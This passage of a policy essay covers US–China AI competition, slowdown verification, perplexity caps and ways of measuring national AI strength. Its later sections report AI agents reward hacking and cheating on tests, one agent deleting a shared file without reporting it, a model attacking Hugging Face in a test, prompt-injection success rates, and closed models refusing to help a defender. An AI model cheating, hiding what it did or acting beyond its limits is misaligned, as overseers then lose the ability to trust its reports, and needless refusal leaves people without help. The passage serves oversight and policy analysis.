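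Sinha makes a related criticism of Amodei's first essay. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a trailing state stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and cutting its chip supply doesn't increase that fear. Yet Sinha counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing AI incident data with Beijing. Sharing incident reports is a small burden by comparison and could give Chinese officials their own reasons for caution.

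### Washington and Beijing reply

President Trump rejected the proposal the next day. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*, though he added that "we can put guardrails". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he also said winning would itself help address the risks. He later called the warnings a hoax. Trump and Amodei both want to keep the American lead, but a lead allows time for safety work only if the leading country is willing to give up part of that lead.

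David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, replied that worried companies were free to slow down on their own. "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He added that they already faced heavy liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. This is a fair point about any single company's responsibility, but if Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI would soon have the most advanced models and the country as a whole would barely slow down. Liability applies only after the damage is done, and a swarm could do more harm than any company could pay for.

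The administration was divided. Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, called Amodei's steps "pretty sensible". Amodei says that by November a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

Beijing objected to the essay's provisions about China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (KPBS, 2026) quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The objection has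 some merit, since Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while asking his own government to hold China back.

The two governments nevertheless kept talking. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control".

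Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned such an agreement. Neither government has announced an agreement to slow down.

### What a mutual slowdown would have to verify

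If both countries slowed down, the length of the delay would no longer depend on the size of the lead. Sixteen months at half speed would give each country eight extra months for safety work, and the gap in capability would stay the same. But the measured lag would grow, because Chinese developers would need 16 months to make the progress that American developers had made in eight. An official in Beijing who looked only at the lag might wrongly conclude that the Americans were cheating.

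Each side would also worry about real cheating. Suppose both agree to half speed, and one secretly continues at full speed for six months before the other notices. The cheater gains three months of progress. If China cheats, an eight-month American lead falls to five, and if the United States cheats, it rises to 11. The leader can therefore tolerate slower detection than its rival can. Under an agreement to run at 90% speed, a side that cheated for six months would gain less than three weeks of progress, so a smaller slowdown is easier to enforce, though it provides less extra time.

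The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) lists what governments would need: checks against secret development and deployment, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and joint monitoring of incidents. The first is the hardest because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but can't easily show whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

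Arms control offers a partial precedent. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions that other countries could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground ones. Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped missile numbers. Satellites could count missiles, but no instrument can measure from outside how fast an AI system is improving its successor. Inspectors could count chips instead, but a laboratory with better methods could make faster progress with the same number.

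Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which has assessed AI risks for the American government, said in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown does not yet exist. He thinks a treaty is unachievable because the Senate would have to ratify it, and he expects Trump and Xi to negotiate a halt only after an AI incident kills many people.

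Kumari reports that Amodei accepts that verification is difficult and proposes several levels of agreement. The easiest would ban certain dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons. Others would test models for acute risks, create a global standards body or limit the speed of self-improvement. A broad limit on progress would be the hardest, because the reward for cheating could be enormous. Amodei argues that any agreement must have strong verification or be narrow enough that a violation would not give one side an overwhelming military advantage.

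In November 2024 the United States and China made a narrow agreement not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Neither can easily check the other's command systems, but each has strong reasons of its own to keep the promise. A laboratory that believes its next model will put it ahead has no such reason to slow down.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

Even a verifiable agreement would need a measure of progress. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed a plan for keeping AI under human control that depends on capping the rate of progress, but he knows no good way to set the cap. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds above which a model needs extra caution, The Korea Times reports, but they share no benchmark.

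In late November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, an idea from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI also published how its own models' perplexity had improved and asked other companies to do the same.

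A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Testers take a text of N tokens and record the probabilities, p₁ to p_N, that the model gave to the tokens that actually followed. Its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

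Perplexity has some advantages over a benchmark. It improves fairly smoothly as developers add compute, so a company can forecast it before training a model. Testers can also measure it on text written after the model was trained, which the developer can't have included in the training data.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but raised several objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. One is that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. This can make it a much better programmer or hacker without improving its predictions. Qian cites an estimate that this later training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late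 2026, up from 5% in early 2024, while the initial training on text will take 7%.

Kaplan therefore expects a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which would let them comply while still making their models more capable. This could be worse for safety than no limit, because training that rewards high scores can also teach a model to cheat.

He also warns that the measure is easy to game. Under a limit, developers would want their models to look weak on a benchmark instead of strong. They could raise a model's perplexity without changing its first choice of token by making it less confident in all its predictions. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If a model gives a sentence a probability of one in a million, its perplexity is 10 when the sentence counts as six tokens and 100 when it counts as three. Regulators could fix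 this second problem by measuring perplexity per letter, but to fix the first they would need access to the model itself.

That access would be uneven between the two countries. Anyone can measure the perplexity of an open-weight Chinese model, though a fair test requires the version before reinforcement learning, which developers don't always release. For closed American models, Beijing would have to rely on the companies' own figures or on evaluators it had agreed to trust.

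## Which measures suit which government decisions?

A diplomat negotiating a limit on AI progress and an army officer buying software need different measurements, and no benchmark serves both. Several organisations have tried to cover the whole competition with broader frameworks. Three published in 2026 produce different results, partly because their makers designed them for different purposes.

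### Three frameworks

The simplest framework, from Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition with China, has four fronts: intelligence (which country has the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience, which means staying politically stable while AI changes the economy. Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects capability to drive much of the other three. It concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. Anthropic wrote the paper to argue for tighter export controls, and the paper gives neither country a score and has little on resilience. The company also sells frontier models, so it has a commercial interest in the front it ranks first.

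JPMorganChase wrote *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) for companies. It compares the two countries on seven dimensions (policy, hardware, models and software, finance, socioeconomics, energy, and military and security) and lists developments in each that clients should watch. It concludes that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, but a narrower and more fragile one than most people assume. The ratings are the bank's own judgements, so another team could use the same dimensions and reach a different verdict. The bank is also somewhat inconsistent about models. In its opening summary it says the gap is smaller than benchmarks suggest, but in its conclusion it calls the American lead in frontier models clear and sustainable.

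Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* is the most quantitative of the three. Rhodium, a research firm, divides AI technology into eight layers, converts market shares in each layer into scores from 0 to 4, and averages the scores for each layer. On these scores, China dominates raw materials and connected devices, and leads in energy. The other side dominates chips, cloud computing and applications, and has a slight edge in telecoms networks. The two are level in AI models.

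That other side is a bloc of the United States and its partners, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Rhodium groups them to persuade Washington that only a coalition can match China's scale. The grouping matters a great deal for chips, because Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory count towards the bloc's score. An American official should therefore read "dominant" as describing what the United States can do while its partners cooperate.

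The frameworks disagree most about models. Rhodium rates the two sides as level, probably because its index counts market share. Chinese developers had 41% of model downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, and American developers had 31%. But Rhodium also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to 14 months since 2023. A minister who saw only the rating might wrongly conclude that Chinese models were as good at hacking as American ones.

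Even where the frameworks agree on the leader, they differ on the size of the lead. JPMorganChase puts US data centre capacity at 1.7 times China's, a figure that covers data centres of every kind, including many with few AI chips. Rhodium cites an estimate that the United States had 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. For spending in 2025, JPMorganChase's figures give a US-to-China ratio of five to one, while Rhodium, which looks only at data centre infrastructure, puts it at ten to one.

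### Why one overall score misleads

Anyone who combines several measures into one score has to decide how much weight to give each. The table combines three familiar figures, the number of models, the number of patents and the amount of investment, each expressed as the American share of the US and Chinese total. All three come from Stanford's AI Index, and the investment figure leaves out Chinese state funds.

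| Measure | American share | Equal weights | Patents count most | Investment counts most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 62.5% | one third | 20% | 20% |
| AI patents, 2024 | 14% | one third | 60% | 20% |
| Private investment, 2025 | 96% | one third | 20% | 60% |
| **Overall score** | | **57%** | **40%** | **73%** |

The same data can put the United States modestly ahead, well behind or far ahead, depending on how the three measures are weighted. If the other two measures share the remaining weight equally, China takes the lead once patents count for more than about 45%. The data cannot determine whether patents should count for that much.

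Changing a definition has a similar effect. Chinese researchers, using a broader definition of AI spending, project that the United States will spend $840 billion in 2026 and China $220 billion. Their figures lower the US share of the total from 96% to 79% and, with equal weights, its overall score from 57% to 52%.

Averages also let a strength in one area cancel a weakness in another, even when production needs both. An official looking for weak points therefore needs the lowest scores rather than the average. On Rhodium's scale, a country that scores 4 for software and 0 for magnets has the same average as a country that scores 2 for each, but the first country can't build robots if its supplier stops selling it magnets. Rhodium gives germanium, a metal used in the fibre-optic cables that connect AI chips, as an example of a weak point. The world produces very little of it, and China controls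 about 79% of that production.

The one legitimate use of a composite score is to track whether a country's position on that particular mix of measures is improving, which requires its compilers to keep the weights and definitions fixed for years.

### Matching the measure to the decision

Jon Schmid, a political scientist at RAND, drew a useful distinction between measures and metrics in Defense News in 2023. A measure is a raw number, such as a count of patents. A metric ties that number to a government goal, such as meeting a specific need of the armed forces. Schmid also praises metrics for capturing American strengths, which is a poor reason to choose them, but the distinction applies to either country.

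An official who used the number of power stations to judge how much AI China could run, for example, would overestimate it. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than twice the projected American capacity. But Huawei's leading system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so with Huawei's hardware China could run only as much AI as about 110 gigawatts would support with Nvidia's. China will probably have too few chips to reach even that level.

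The next table applies the same idea to six decisions:

| Decision | Best available measure | Main error | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Compute the rival can use, including chips it rents abroad | Analysts miss smuggled, stockpiled and rented chips | Every quarter and after each rule change |
| Release of a dangerous model | Direct tests of the dangerous ability, with safeguards on and off | Skilled users may get more from the model than testers did | Before each release or major update |
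| Military procurement | Results in exercises against an opponent trying to defeat the system | The opponent may be less inventive than a real enemy | At each major exercise and after each model update |
| Industrial policy | Costs and output in similar companies with and without AI | Better-run companies may adopt AI first | Every year |
| Alliances | Time and cost for important users in partner countries to change suppliers | Users may misjudge this until they have to switch | Every two years and after any loss of access |
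| Talks with a rival | Gap in the ability under discussion, on tests both sides can rerun | Laboratories may have better unreleased models | Before each round |

**Export controls** affect compute directly and models only indirectly, so benchmark scores are a poor test of whether the controls work. Compute estimates also have wide margins of error. Rhodium estimates that China could make enough processor dies for 1.2 million to more than 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, depending on how many dies are faulty and how much factory capacity goes to AI. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has yet to mass-produce reliably, so counting only dies could overstate the supply several times over.

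For **release rules**, the national lead matters little. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whichever country is ahead. The rival's position matters mainly because it limits how long a restriction is useful. For example, open-weight models are about six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If hospitals need nine months to repair their systems, holding back a closed model leaves them two or three months short, so the government also has to speed up the repairs.

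In **military procurement**, officials need evidence about their own troops as much as about the enemy's. Anthropic writes that Beijing could field a new AI capability within weeks. The Pentagon can take 12 to 18 months just to certify that a system is secure, and nobody has published comparable Chinese figures. JPMorganChase sees gradual gains in intelligence, logistics and decision-making so far, but no decisive shift in the military balance. Exercises should therefore record routine performance, such as how long a staff takes to plan an operation and how many mistakes it makes.

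The effects of **industrial policy** are the most likely to be measured accurately, because a government can design its programme to make that possible. If more companies apply for an AI subsidy than the budget can fund, officials can choose among them by lottery and compare winners with losers a year later. The lottery removes the error in the table, because well-run companies are no more likely than others to win.

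For decisions about **alliances**, customer counts mislead partly because many companies already run several models side by side, as Rhodium notes. Partners also worry about losing access to American models. Export rules forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for all users days after its launch, when someone found a way around its safeguards. The US government should measure its own reliability as a supplier alongside Huawei's prices.

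**Talks** require a narrow measure, because two governments can't negotiate over an "overall lead". Negotiators also need some idea of how the rival sees the gap. Zhou Hongyi, who heads the Chinese security company 360, says China is under "one-way transparency", in which American models can find flaws in Chinese systems that Chinese models can't yet see. Whether or not he is right, a negotiator who didn't know about this fear would misread what Beijing wanted from an agreement on hacking.

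How often governments should update a measure depends on how fast the thing it measures changes. METR's estimate that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months implies roughly a tenfold increase in a year, so a year-old capability test is nearly useless to someone deciding whether to release a model. A year-old list of rare earth mines outside China is still adequate, because a new mine there takes about eight years to open.

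### Safety as part of a country's standing

Most comparisons of national strength leave out whether a country's AI models behave as people intend. This is a serious gap because an army or company gets less from a capable model if it has to check everything the model does.

Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched the newest source, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to get credit for a task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and never reported it.

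Two American models cheated most often, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot were also among the worst. Other American models cheated much less often. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

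A second benchmark tests whether models obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google's model resisted these attacks best, although Google also has the model that cheats most. The worst result, 94.3%, was again for an American model, an open-weight one from Nvidia.

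Older tests show the same spread within each country. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists scores out of 1 on a Stanford test of how well models refuse harmful requests. The five American models averaged 0.74 and the three Chinese ones 0.61. But Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.79, higher than the models from Google, Meta and xAI, and xAI's model scored lowest, at 0.40. CAISI found a much larger gap between the two countries' models when it tested DeepSeek in 2025, but the American models in that comparison all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that do best on most of these tests.

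A national average is thus a poor summary, and the right measure depends on the danger. For accidents, governments should weight each model by how much people use it. If 90% of a country's AI work runs on models that cheat 2% of the time and 10% on models that cheat 50% of the time, the weighted cheating rate is 6.8%. For deliberate misuse, the widely available model with the weakest safeguards matters most, because a criminal can choose it. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of reliably breaking a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among four leading American models.

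Gray Swan's figures call for some caution. The cheating test covers only 20 models, so adding one could noticeably change a country's result. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks because the company keeps them private. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. But it also does private work for AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. Nvidia's very bad result on hidden instructions is some evidence against favouritism.

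The rates also depend on the test's design. On CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Muse Spark 1.3 had the next-lowest rate, at 39%, and that DeepSeek and Gemini both cheated 75% of the time. OpenAI's models have the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test, but any OpenAI model in the CheatBench ranking must have cheated at least 39% of the time. Governments should not trust either test's exact percentages until the two teams explain the difference.

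Even a low rate of cheating can matter. If an agent meets 100 opportunities to cheat in a day and has a 0.8% chance of taking each one, the chance that it cheats at least once is about 55%.

Resistance to oversight is harder to compare between countries, because testers need to see how a model behaves when it can't tell it is being watched. Governments could count real incidents instead. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve a hacking challenge in a test, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). This serious failure of control happened in the country with the most capable models, and their capability made it worse. But counting incidents will make a laboratory that investigates and reports its failures look more dangerous than one that hides them.

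The same incident exposed a flaw in tests that count every refusal as safe. Rhodium reports that when Hugging Face asked closed commercial models to help it stop the attack, their safeguards blocked the request, and Hugging Face turned to Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2. Such a test would have given the closed models a perfect score for refusing to help a defender.

### Rules for honest measurement

Officials who can choose how to weight the measures, which tests to use or when to publish can often get the answer they want. Agencies can limit this by committing to their tests before seeing any results, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The commitment has to include the software that connects a model to the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for its model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, while the test's owner measured 63%. The owner also got 99%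 when it used a new connecting program. An agency that gave one country's models the better program could make that country appear far ahead on the same puzzles.

Agencies should also read the records of how models got their answers. Researchers at the security company Dreadnode audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking tasks (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. CAISI had found far fewer cases in its own logs, so the amount of cheating found probably depends on the test and on how hard the auditors look.

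Published error ranges should reflect choices about tests and weights as well as statistical error. CAISI's margin for DeepSeek V4 Pro did not reflect those choices. A more useful report would recalculate the lag with each reasonable set of weights, with and without the secret tests, and give ministers the whole range. If the range runs from three to nine months, a policy that works only if the lag is eight months is risky.

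The people who measure a lead should not work for the people who promote it. CAISI breaks this rule because it is part of the Commerce Department. In 2010 Britain gave its economic forecasting to an independent Office for Budget Responsibility because chancellors had an incentive to forecast optimistically. An AI testing agency could likewise have a director with a fixed term and a publication calendar that ministers can't change. But legal independence has limits. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

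Forecasts should also be specific enough to check, since most policies depend on where a rival will be in a year or two. Anthropic, for example, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. JPMorganChase's lists of things to watch are mostly open questions that can't be marked right or wrong, such as whether Chinese chipmakers can expand without the most advanced machines.

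Agencies can score forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s. It is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An analyst who gave an 80% chance that a Chinese model would lead CAISI's scale by the end of 2027 would score 0.64 if none did, while one who gave 30% would score 0.09. Lower is better. One forecast proves little, because events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five, but the average over 50 forecasts would show whose judgement deserves weight. It would also have embarrassed some of the agencies that predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles.

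Some results should stay secret. A report that explains how a model broke into a power company's network would help attackers, and a detailed estimate of an unreleased Chinese model might reveal the spy who supplied the information. Eisenhower couldn't use the U-2 photographs to rebut claims of a missile gap because that would have exposed their source. Test questions should also stay secret because they lose their value once developers can train on them. News that the gap between the two sides is narrow could also lead both to cut safety work, as models of AI races predict under some conditions.

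But secrecy also lets officials publish the flattering results and withhold the rest. An agency can reduce that risk by announcing every test before running it, so that outsiders will notice if a report is missing. It can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of secret questions and forecasts. When the agency releases the file years later, outsiders can check it against the hash to confirm that nobody altered it. In the meantime, a legislative committee that includes the opposition can read the full results and say publicly whether the government's summary is fair.
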